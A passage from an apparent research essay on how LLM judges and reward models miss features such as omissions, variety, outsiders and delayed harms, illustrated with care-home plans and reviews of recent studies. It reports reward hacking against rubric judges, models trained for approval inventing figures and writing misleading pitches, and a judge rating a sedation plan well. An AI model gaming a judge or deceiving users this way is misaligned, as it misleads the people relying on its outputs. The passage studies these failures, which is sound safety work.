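People may not have this weakness. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues cite, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that researchers had seeded with errors. The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of each. Reviewing these messages is also a different task from reviewing the clinical notes. The study shows that omissions are not always harder to catch than factual errors, but it gives little reason to trust a hurried human reader.

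The weakness also appears outside medicine. AbsenceBench, a test that Fu and colleagues published in 2025, gives models an original document and an edited copy. According to Fox and colleagues, models found insertions with scores of 86.2% to 99.5% on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. When the edit removed text instead, scores fell by 56.9% on average. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the attention mechanism, which lets a language model draw on earlier parts of its input by matching against text that is there. When text has been removed, there is nothing to match. When they put placeholder marks where text had been removed, models recovered much of the loss.

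These scores are for models from 2025, and stronger models may now be much better at comparing two documents. But judging a plan is harder than either test in one way, because the judge has no original document or conversation transcript that mentions the residents' choices. It has to work out for itself that the plan should say who decides. On the other hand, leaving the residents' wishes out of an entire plan for their lives may be easier to notice than leaving out one of the dozens of facts in a clinical note. We don't yet know which of these differences matters more.

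A plan for an ordinary home might not mention that residents have choices, since everyone takes that for granted. A judge that penalized every such omission would penalize good plans too, much as the yes-or-no judges flagged a third of the perfect notes.

### When plans are selected by a judge that sometimes notices

Suppose the care-home judge now gives choice the same weight as comfort and safety, and the plan that lets residents set their own routines scores 24. The staff-run plan earns 17 for comfort and safety together. If the judge detects that staff decide everything, it gives 1 mark for choice, for a total of 18. If it doesn't, it scores choice as if residents had as much say as in other homes and gives 9 marks, for a total of 26. This error is plausible, since rubric judges have given credit for claims that a response never made. If *p* is the chance that the judge detects the staff's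 control, the staff-run plan scores 26 − 8*p* on average.

| How the staff-run plan is written | Chance that the judge notices | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| It states that staff fix every routine | 90% | 18.8 |
| It mentions this once in a long timetable | 30% | 23.6 |
| It never mentions who decides | 5% | 25.6 |

The percentages are invented, but their order follows the evidence. Knowledge of human values makes a large difference in the top row. A judge that gave choice no weight would prefer the staff-run plan however it was written, but this judge clearly rejects the version that discloses what the plan does. In the bottom row, the same knowledge makes no difference, and the judge prefers the version that leaves this out to the good plan.

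The result in the middle row depends on whether the developer averages the judge's scores or relies on single readings. On average, the plan with the long timetable loses narrowly, by 23.6 to 24. But in a single reading it scores 26 seven times out of ten and 18 otherwise, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring plan will tend to pick one where the judge missed something. If the judge reads four such plans once each and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one scores 26 is over 99%. Even for the openly staff-run plan, if there were twenty versions, the chance that the judge would miss the problem in at least one is 88%.

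Averaging many readings would fix the top two rows, because it brings each plan's score close to that plan's average, but it can't fix the bottom row. In the clinical tests, asking a judge eight times instead of once improved its results on omissions by about 0.04 on average, so most of its failures were probably not random lapses.

The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study caught between a quarter and a third of omissions, close to the rate in the middle row. A judge that met Barnett's standard by matching them would be useful for choosing among a few ordinary plans, most of which don't take away residents' choices. It would offer little protection against a process that generates many plans that do. Barnett is right that a model can give sensible answers about what people value, and those answers make it much harder for a plan to win while openly sacrificing something important. But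 human-level judgment is least reliable under the strongest optimization pressure.

Knowledge of human values may also change what the winning plans look like. If a judge gives choice no weight, the winning plan may state the staff's control plainly on the first page, where a relative can read it. A judge that values choice but overlooks omissions gives higher scores to plans that leave out who decides. The relative would then have to notice the omission the judge missed.

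## Which kinds of features are most likely to be missing?

A judge can miss a feature because the feature never varied in its training comparisons, because raters overlooked it, or because the plan's text leaves it out. These gaps follow patterns, so we can predict some of what a judge will ignore before anyone optimizes against it. The evidence for these predictions varies widely in strength. We call it measured if researchers have observed the gap in language models or their training data, and indirect if they have observed something similar in another setting. We call a prediction argued if it has neither kind of evidence.

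### What preference data vary and reward

For reward models, the first place to look for missing features is the comparisons they are trained on. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) audits seven widely used preference datasets. It distinguishes measurable preferences, which are the features that differ between the two answers in a pair, from expressed preferences, which are the features that predict which answer people chose.

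The researchers first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. A program then turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning, and the researchers subtracted one vector from the other in each pair of answers. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that represented each difference using about four of 32 recurring features. GPT-5 described each feature in words, and a smaller model checked the descriptions against new pairs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when length stayed the same. Measured as improvement over random guessing, the features predicted people's choices about two-thirds as well as a trained reward model did.

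A developer settles much of what a judge can learn by choosing how to generate the answers, before anyone compares them. Two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave contributors the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but generated the answers differently. In PRISM, 21 language models answered independently, and their answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with a sensitive question at all. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers under an instruction to reflect diverse values, and those answers differed in content, such as whether they mentioned social justice or the environment.

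The next table lists some of the expressed preferences. LMArena is the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena, and HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
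| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the individual's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

Leaving room for individual preferences, the feature with the +1, is close to an ignored variable. About one pair of answers in eight differed on it, and the difference had almost no effect on people's choices. The feature concerns how an answer is worded, so this doesn't establish that the same people would be indifferent to a plan that took choices away. But a reward model trained on these comparisons would learn little preference for a plan to consult residents.

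The −34 is a different problem. Three-quarters of the annotators described their politics as center or left, so hostility to environmental causes is an unlikely explanation. Movva and colleagues looked at the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. A reward model could still carry the penalty over to plans where the environment matters, and giving the feature a negative weight there would be worse than giving it none.

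An audit like this, with 32 features per dataset, finds common differences but will miss one that occurs in one pair in ten thousand. It can show what a judge will mostly learn from the data, but it cannot prove that a difference is absent.

*Value Imprint*, an older audit by Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), counted topics instead. Five researchers labeled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, giving each text one of seven values. Seeking information for practical use accounted for 37% and knowledge for its own sake for 31%. The smallest category, at 3%, was justice and human and animal rights, which includes privacy and autonomy. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three full datasets. It assigned the rights category to 1.76% of HH-RLHF, 0.17% of Alpaca GPT-4-LLM (a dataset of GPT-4 answers), and 0.04% of OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, or about eight of 19,578 texts. Human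 reviewers agreed with the classifier on 84% of a sample, so shares this small are rough estimates.

These figures record how often a topic comes up, but a reward model can learn how a topic affects approval only from pairs of answers that differ on it. In HH-RLHF, the rights category had exactly the same share among chosen and rejected texts. This is weak evidence that the category never affected the choice, because the two texts in a pair are identical up to the last reply and the classifier read at most 128 tokens of each, so in many pairs it probably never reached the part that differed.

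### Conditions that never change

Almost every plan that anyone has compared involved people who were conscious and could leave if they disliked it, so the comparisons don't show how much either condition matters. For example, two care-home plans may differ in menus, staffing and medication, but residents can walk out the front door under both.

Soares imagines a learner that asks its makers about anything its examples leave unclear. It might ask about wind patterns in the first week and differences in elevation in the second, and not ask whether brains are necessary until long after its makers have lost interest. People find it obvious that brains matter more than wind, but the examples don't show this.

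Researchers have measured this mechanism in the maze agents and the feeding robot described earlier. There are only arguments that language-model judges ignore consciousness or freedom to leave, and they are probably more likely to ignore consciousness. People write a great deal about prisons, kidnappings and locked wards, so a language model has plenty of text from which to learn that confinement is bad. Outside philosophy, people write much less about a world where everything continues as normal except that nobody experiences it.

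### Things too obvious to write down

Pretraining can fill a gap in the comparisons only if people write about what is missing. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, showed that how often something appears in text is a poor guide to how often it happens, a mismatch they called reporting bias. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. The text mentioned people being late fifteen times as often as people being on time. Per mile traveled, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as an airplane, yet plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

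One explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, so they rarely mention that a man has two legs. Speakers also prefer to talk about what is interesting, which is why they mention murder more often than breathing.

Text still conveys some obvious facts despite reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people report unsurprising things if they value them enough, and that text often implies obvious facts without stating them. A careful reader of "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" can infer that dropped glasses usually break. A language model trained on trillions of words has seen many such sentences. Recent tests suggest that these models usually have the obvious fact available and that the difficulty is getting them to act on it.

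The best-known test began as a joke in February 2026, when people on social media asked chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Most chatbots recommended walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 500 everyday questions built around unstated conditions of this type. The models chose correctly 84% of the time on average when a condition applied, but only 61.5% of the time when the condition was that some object had to be present, as at the car wash. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on those questions.

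A right answer can also mislead, because the model may have reached it for the wrong reason. A model might recommend driving because the car has to be there, or because driving seems the safer recommendation whatever the errand. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit removes the condition, for instance by replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp. All ten models they tested sometimes still acted on the removed condition, in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for people. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition that applied, but it acted on absent ones 18% of the time. Similarly, a judge that marks down a care-home plan for locking the doors at night may be weighing residents' freedom, or it may mark down anything that sounds restrictive, including a lock on the medicine cabinet.

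For seven models that anyone can download, the researchers read the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly while varying the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Distance would make no difference to a model that treated the car's presence as a requirement. But the preference for walking faded with distance, just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, and the need for the car lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount. The six models that recommended walking switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. In effect, these models added the need for the car to the other considerations, when it should have ruled out walking. A judge that worked this way would give residents' freedom to leave a fixed number of points, so enough comfort could outweigh its loss.

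For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote 1,145 harder questions that hide an impossible premise among numbers. For example, someone might ask for the quickest schedule for carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and declined to go along in 54.8% of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30%. These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept the questions that had tripped up a model. In 44% of all cases, GLM-5.1 recognized the problem but carried on with the task anyway. Models could often supply the missing fact once the distracting task was removed, although the researchers tested this on cases where the models had already shown some awareness of it.

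The evidence about which features are missed comes from measurements of models that answer questions, so it is only indirect evidence about models that judge. A judge reading a detailed timetable, with staff hours and costs for every task, could plausibly overlook that residents have to be awake for a six o'clock breakfast.

### Things that accompany something visible

When expressed and real contentment always occur together, a judge's score can depend mostly on the expressed kind. Because judges read text, any feature visible in the text has the same advantage over a hidden feature that accompanies it.

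Measurements of the HH-RLHF dataset show that annotators marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, presumably because they wanted an assistant that knew the answer. Knowing the answer and sounding sure often go together, but only the confident tone is visible in the text. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these data may simply learn to avoid any sign of doubt, and cite earlier work in which training on HH-RLHF made models more overconfident.

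Researchers discovered overconfidence because they can check whether an answer is correct, but they have no comparable way to check contentment. A developer could collect plans in which residents sound happy but are miserable, but would first need evidence of their misery other than what they say. The case that inner states are likely to be missing therefore still rests on argument alone, and it will probably be the hardest to test.

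### Properties of a whole set of plans

The features discussed so far belong to a single plan, but a judge can also miss features of a set of plans, such as variety. Suppose a company runs a thousand similar care homes and has the judge choose a plan for each. Some residents like a quiet home and others a lively one, so people benefit if the homes differ. The company's total score is the sum of the thousand scores. Replacing any lower-scoring plan with the highest-scoring one raises that total, so the total is highest when every home has the same plan. Variety has no weight, even if the judge would argue for it, because the judge scores each plan separately, and more or better comparisons of single plans wouldn't fix this.

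Reinforcement learning with a penalty β has a softer version of the same effect. At the optimum, training multiplies the model's original odds of writing plan A instead of plan B by

e^((score of A − score of B)/β).

Suppose 60% of people prefer quiet plans and 40% prefer lively ones, and the starting model writes both equally often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in score is ln(0.6/0.4), so the final odds of a quiet plan are 1.5^(1/β). With β at 1, the model writes quiet plans 60% of the time, which matches people's tastes, but with β at 0.1 it writes them 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) makes this argument about the standard methods of training on preferences and shows that they greatly over-represent the majority whenever people's preferences conflict.

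Real models do lose variety while their scores improve. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers release a copy from every stage of training. The researchers collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and calculated the effective number of different answers, which is 1 if all are identical and 16 if all are unrelated. In creative writing, this number fell from 6.9 for the original model to about 2.6 for the fully trained ones. Yet a GPT-4.1-mini judge comparing stories in pairs preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Those stories may well have been better, but comparing them in pairs could not measure the loss of variety across the whole set.

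Optimizing for approval did not cause most of this loss, though. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, averaged over all 15 tasks, as a share of the original model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitating examples | Training on preferences | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
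| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | – | 93% |

The version that reasons first was trained to imitate only two other models, which seems to have reduced its variety before any training on preferences. The reinforcement learning in these experiments mostly rewarded answers that a program could check, so the last row does not show that optimizing against a judge is harmless. Some of the lost variety consisted of different wrong answers, so losing it was an improvement.

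Other work points to causes that predate the judge. According to *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), most of the answers Olmo 3 favors however a question is worded are already present after pretraining. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models are more varied than the human texts they should match. It also cites evidence that annotators prefer typical wording even among equally correct answers, so a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would still favor conventional wording.

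Variety across companies' models also matters, because it would protect residents if each chain of homes used a different model. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) doubt that this variety exists. In *Artificial Hivemind*, they collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. Answers to the same request from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, on a scale where unrelated answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Two models independently produced an identical motto for a social media page.

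Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that unrelated answers make too easy a baseline. Two answers to one request share a topic and a format even if their ideas are unrelated. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs passed that mark two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains, but less than the raw numbers suggest. Nobody has yet collected human answers to the same requests for comparison. Both groups agree that certain answers dominate. Asked for a metaphor about time, 15 newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their answers.

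Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each answer in a large set. The scores of reward models and language-model judges tracked the average human ratings less closely among answers that people rated about equally good. This is partly expected, because small differences are harder to track than large ones. But it means that when several plans are about equally good, the judge's choice among them may reflect nothing that people care about, and a company that always uses the top-scoring plan will impose that choice on every home.

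The evidence that variety gets no weight comes from measurements, and the argument about the thousand homes explains why it gets none. It is less certain how much optimization reduces variety beyond what imitation has already removed.

### People and animals outside the conversation

The person who compares two answers is usually the person who asked the question, or someone standing in for them. Other people affected by the answer have no vote. LMArena's users marked down refusals by 31 points, even though the refused requests were often toxic. The raters for HH-RLHF, who were supposed to consider harmlessness, tended to favor refusals. This suggests that instructions to raters can get them to consider harm to other people, at least where the harm is plain.

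Pretraining may not make up for their absence. Gordon and Van Durme remark that reports of a forest fire give the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but seldom the number of deer. Such reports usually leave out the deer because most writers and readers do not care very much about them, and a model that learned its values from these reports would have learned those priorities quite accurately. Future people are worse off than the deer because they do not appear in the reports at all and cannot compare answers.

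Soares gives an example in which nobody intends harm. A machine has to find a way to clear cancer cells from a patient without hurting the patient. The goal rules out harm only to the patient, so the machine could meet it by stealing resources, covering the countryside with laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on.

The closest measurements come from the two audits, and both are indirect. Rights make up a tiny share of the older datasets, which limits what a judge could learn about them but doesn't show that it learned nothing. The penalty for mentioning sustainability came from conversations where it was irrelevant. Many people would also give outsiders some weight, but not much. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes a rescue in which the family dog dies fetching help as clearly acceptable, but worse than one in which the dog lives. A small weight like that protects the dog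 only if saving it sacrifices little else or the judge's score has diminishing returns. For a care home, the outsiders include night staff, neighbors, people on the waiting list and the animals its food comes from.

### Effects that come later

A plan describes what staff will do. It covers the effects on residents three years later only if the writer forecasts them, and a rater who spends two minutes on a comparison is unlikely to do so if the writer hasn't. Suppose staff dress every resident each morning. This is quick, it prevents falls, and residents may appreciate it. After a year, some residents who used to dress themselves no longer can.

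People seem to leave out the future even when they describe what is in front of them. Someone describing a photograph of a boy throwing a ball does not add that the ball will fall. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched four large collections of captions used to train models that interpret images. Between 0.1% and 0.6% of the captions actually conveyed that one thing came before or after another. Open models trained on such data scored an average of 54 points below people on questions about time, space, number and negation. Larger models and more captions of the same kind did not close the gap. This evidence is indirect and not very close to the case of language models, which learn from far richer text than captions, including novels and medical studies that describe many consequences.

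The audits suggest that forecasts might not help a plan even if the writer included them. In Community Alignment, people preferred answers that were optimistic and left out criticism, and they marked down answers that dwelt on harms and negative consequences. Reddit users preferred the opposite. A judge trained on the Community Alignment choices could rank a plan that admits its risks to residents' independence below the same plan without that admission. No experiment here has tested this on plans, and the case that delayed effects are likely to be missing still rests mostly on argument.

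### Harms that a good plan avoids

Listing what a good plan should contain is much easier than listing everything it should not do. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* parodies an attempt to write the second list, which has no natural end, for the mother in the burning building. The wish is to get her outside, but not by exploding the building, making the walls crumble so that there is no longer an inside, or waiting until the fire is over and someone carries out her body. People don't notice that a wish permits these outcomes because they never consider plans they would find horrifying, so a rubric is least likely to mention the worst plans.

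A second difficulty is that written descriptions rarely mention what is absent. A plan for a decent home doesn't say that staff will not read residents' letters, just as a caption for a picture of a dog and a cat wouldn't normally say "there are no parrots". Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of LAION's two billion captions use negation to describe what the picture shows. If good and bad plans both leave out the letters, a judge comparing their texts can't tell which plans would let staff read them. Judges also have trouble noticing omissions even when they have the source document.

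A language-model judge is more likely to miss unfamiliar harms than familiar ones. Language models are fairly good at avoiding familiar wrongs, and HH-RLHF penalizes help with violence and crime. A general instruction to mark down anything harmful covers more harms than a list, but the paired questions about couches and lamps show the risk that a judge will object too readily. The evidence that descriptions leave out harms is indirect, and the claim that the list of harms is endless rests on argument.

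### A ranking for the care home

In the table, the judge is a reward model built from a recent language model, trained on comparisons between ordinary care-home plans, and used to score plans one at a time. A missing feature matters more when the judge is more likely to ignore it and when the available plans can change it. The table ranks the seven kinds of features twice, once for a manager choosing among plans that a normal home might adopt and once for a search that can propose changes no home has tried. The order is a judgment based on the evidence above, and neighboring ranks could easily swap.

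| Feature the judge may ignore | Evidence | Rank among ordinary plans | Rank when plans can change anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety between homes | Measured | 1 | 6 |
| Residents' abilities in three years' time | Mostly argued | 2 | 5 |
| Night staff, neighbors and animals | Indirect | 3 | 4 |
| Residents being awake for breakfast | Measured for answering questions | 4 | 7 |
| Staff not reading residents' letters | Indirect and argued | 5 | 3 |
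| Real contentment behind expressed contentment | Measured for confidence, argued for contentment | 6 | 2 |
| Residents being conscious and free to leave | Argued | 7 | 1 |

Among ordinary plans, variety is the feature most likely to be missing, because it disappears once every home adopts the winning plan, even if none of the plans is bad. Delayed effects and effects on outsiders come next, because ordinary plans often differ in both without mentioning it. The bottom two rows will not cause problems here, because residents of ordinary homes are conscious under every plan, and those who say they are content mostly are.

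The order nearly reverses once a search can change conditions that were always fixed before. A plan that cannot work, such as serving breakfast to people who are asleep, will fail visibly on the first morning. Uniform homes are a loss, but residents can still live well in them. If residents are no longer conscious, comfort and safety are worth nothing to them, which is the case where values multiply. Residents are also most likely to express contentment they don't feel when a plan can act on them directly instead of improving their lives.

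Sedation combines these dangers and is already possible. Sedated residents don't wander off, rarely complain and look peaceful, so a judge of comfort and safety could rate their care highly. The ordinary plans being compared would hardly ever have differed in how awake they left people. A language model's training data probably includes enough about the overuse of sedatives in care homes for the model to reject a plan that openly proposes it. The model is less likely to reject a plan that lists "evening calming medication as needed" among routine items such as the supper menu and the laundry schedule.

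## What happened when models were optimized against judges with gaps?

The experiments closest to the care-home example optimized short texts, such as medical advice and sales pitches, rather than plans. Researchers trained or steered models to satisfy a judge of these texts, then checked whether something the judge neglected had got worse.

### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions and, in separate runs, science questions. Each question had its own rubric. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and makes many mistakes. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with stronger models on 92% of criteria. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but was not used in training.

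With the weak judge, much of the apparent progress came from the judge's mistakes. Every 25 training steps, the researchers reviewed the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. In the medical run, all three panel members rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. In the science run, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

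A more accurate judge therefore reduced verifier failure, but the trained model still got worse in ways the rubric barely covered. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without the rubric. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

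| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the scoring instructions. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding something, and checks that the answer was correct made up 3.6%. Because the score was a weighted sum, this small weight did little to protect correctness. With about 26 criteria per rubric, an average criterion carried nearly 4% of the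 weight, so including one more fact could make up for failing every check on correctness.

Correctness ratings fell, but the rating scale counted errors, so a longer answer could score lower without being less accurate sentence by sentence. As answers to a question met more of the criteria for what to include, the share of their claims that were false hardly changed, but the number rose, so a patient would read more false statements.

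Even without the rubric, the comparison prompt listed the five specific qualities in the table and included an instruction to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it directs attention to the faults that training had produced. The panel's grading of individual criteria agreed fairly well with that of human experts on a separate set of answers, but nobody checked its overall preferences against people's. The researchers also trained each configuration only once.

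*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal. Before any training, the researchers also measured what a medical rubric rewarded. They edited an untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded the average change in score, out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Add correct material that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
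| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

This is close to a direct measurement of weight as defined at the start. Deleting the most important advice changed the score about as much as rewording the answer did, so in practice that advice had almost no weight. An answer that left it out and named one more item would score higher.

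The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters using detailed rubrics. Its coverage, measured by its score on similar rubrics, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This was measured by criteria that physicians had written and that played no part in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in text.

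*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. To test this, the researchers changed the reward calculation and retrained the model.

| How the reward was calculated | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with critical criteria counted three times | 32.0 | 25.3 |
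| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall mark based on the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Neither tripling the critical weights nor shortening the answers helped. The last two methods recovered about a third of the loss while using the original criteria word for word, so part of the loss came from how the judge combined the criteria.

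This only partly contradicts Mahmoud and colleagues, who blame what the rubrics leave out. When the judge gave one overall mark instead of adding up separate criteria, appropriateness still fell by 17 points. The missing criteria may explain some of that drop. In both explanations, the fault lies in the scoring instructions, so *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training starts.

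### Judges that could not see what mattered

In other experiments, the judge never received the information it needed. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), all at the company Hosho, created such a gap on purpose in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. They took 1,080 answers that two language models had written to instructions with checkable constraints, such as length, format or keywords. Gemini 2.5 Flash criticized each answer, the model that had written it revised it, and a program counted how many of the 1,664 constraints the revised answers met. The original answers had met 84%.

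| Feedback given before revision | Constraints met afterward |
|---|---|
| Criticism from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| None, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Criticism from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| An exact list of failed constraints from the program | 90% |

The first and third rows used the same model as the judge, so the missing instructions account for the difference. Feedback from the judge that saw only the answer led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. When simply told to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56.

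Only some of this damage looks like the loss of something the judge ignored. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had marked something correct as an error, which it would not have done if it gave the constraint no weight. In the other 146 cases, the judge hadn't mentioned the constraint, and the model broke it while changing something else. This is closer to a care-home plan giving up residents' choices to improve safety, though even here, revision alone would have broken some constraints.

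Kumar and colleagues also repeated the process on 300 of the answers. With criticism from the judge that saw only the answer, the share of constraints met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. Most of the loss came in the first round. When the model acted on only the judge's most serious complaint, the loss in one round was about 60% smaller.

Few real judges would see an answer without the question, so a follow-up test showed the judge the user's request with the constraints removed, as if the developer had given them separately. The share of constraints met fell by 8 points, and two repeats gave almost the same result. The harm was less clear on other tasks. On factual questions, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% with a judge that lacked the source material, but it also fell to 74% when the model was only told to revise. On arithmetic, the instruction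 to revise did more harm than the judge's criticism.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models for approval, whereas the previous experiment neither trained a model nor selected answers by score. A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters who each chose between two messages, and the models learned to imitate the winning messages. In the version of training reported below, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

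The audience saw the messages but not the product descriptions, biographies or articles behind them, so it usually could not tell whether a detail was invented. Its instructions were to pick the product the character would buy, the candidate they would support or the post they would like, with no mention of truth. The models were prompted to stay faithful to the source, but the audience's choices did not enforce this.

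El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for several problems. The table gives the percentage of messages in which it found each one.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Campaign speeches with figures not in the source | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media posts with figures not in the source | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
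| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

Truthfulness got worse in five of the six comparisons, but the changes were mostly small. The paper's summary reports a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which corresponds to the Llama model's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. With 1,024 test products, that is about three more misleading pitches. The largest change was in the Qwen model's posts, where the number with invented figures rose from about 17 to about 49. One of these posts changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

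The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misleading pitches still became more common, but invented figures in campaign speeches did not increase on average.

El and Zou showed human participants pairs of product descriptions, one from the original Llama model and one from the trained version, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version 56% of the time. Like the simulated audience, they had no product information to check the descriptions against, so replacing the language-model judge with human buyers would still have left accuracy unchecked.

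### Decline or extreme?

Most of these losses fell short of the collapse that Theorem 1 describes. The closest case is the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where one criterion was whether an answer avoided repetition and unhelpful material. The untrained model's answers met it 35% to 42% of the time. Among the trained model's answers that the evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred overall, at most 1% met it. Even this result is extreme only on a yes-or-no test, since an answer that fails could still become more repetitive.

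The losses were limited partly because the neglected qualities usually had some weight, and partly because the researchers set outside limits on length. Mahmoud and colleagues capped answers at 2,000 tokens, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deducted marks from answers over 4,096 tokens. Without such limits, conciseness could have fallen further. Optimization was also fairly mild in some cases. El and Zou trained on their data only once, and Kumar and colleagues stopped after three rounds.

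With heavier training, much of the damage came early. In a repeat of the medical experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 training steps and to 23.8 by step 300. A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented most of the fall, leaving appropriateness at 49.3 in the main comparison, but coverage rose by less than 2 points. A weaker penalty also eliminated most of the gain in coverage, yet it prevented almost none of the fall in appropriateness.

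The neglected quality sometimes improved. On a common set of four criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in conversation, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers could not explain the rise. The Llama model in *Moloch's Bargain* also invented fewer figures in its social media posts after training. Both results fit the earlier point that an ignored variable moves in whichever direction helps the score, although neither study measured that connection directly.

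None of these four studies used a reward model trained on preference comparisons, so they provide little evidence about weights lost in learning. The closest evidence is still the failure of the robots that Tien and colleagues trained on learned rewards.

### When the evaluator has the same gap

A loss shows up only if somebody or something measures it, and most of the measurements above came from language models. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score in a form that makes the problem easy to see:

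judge's score = true value + bias + noise.

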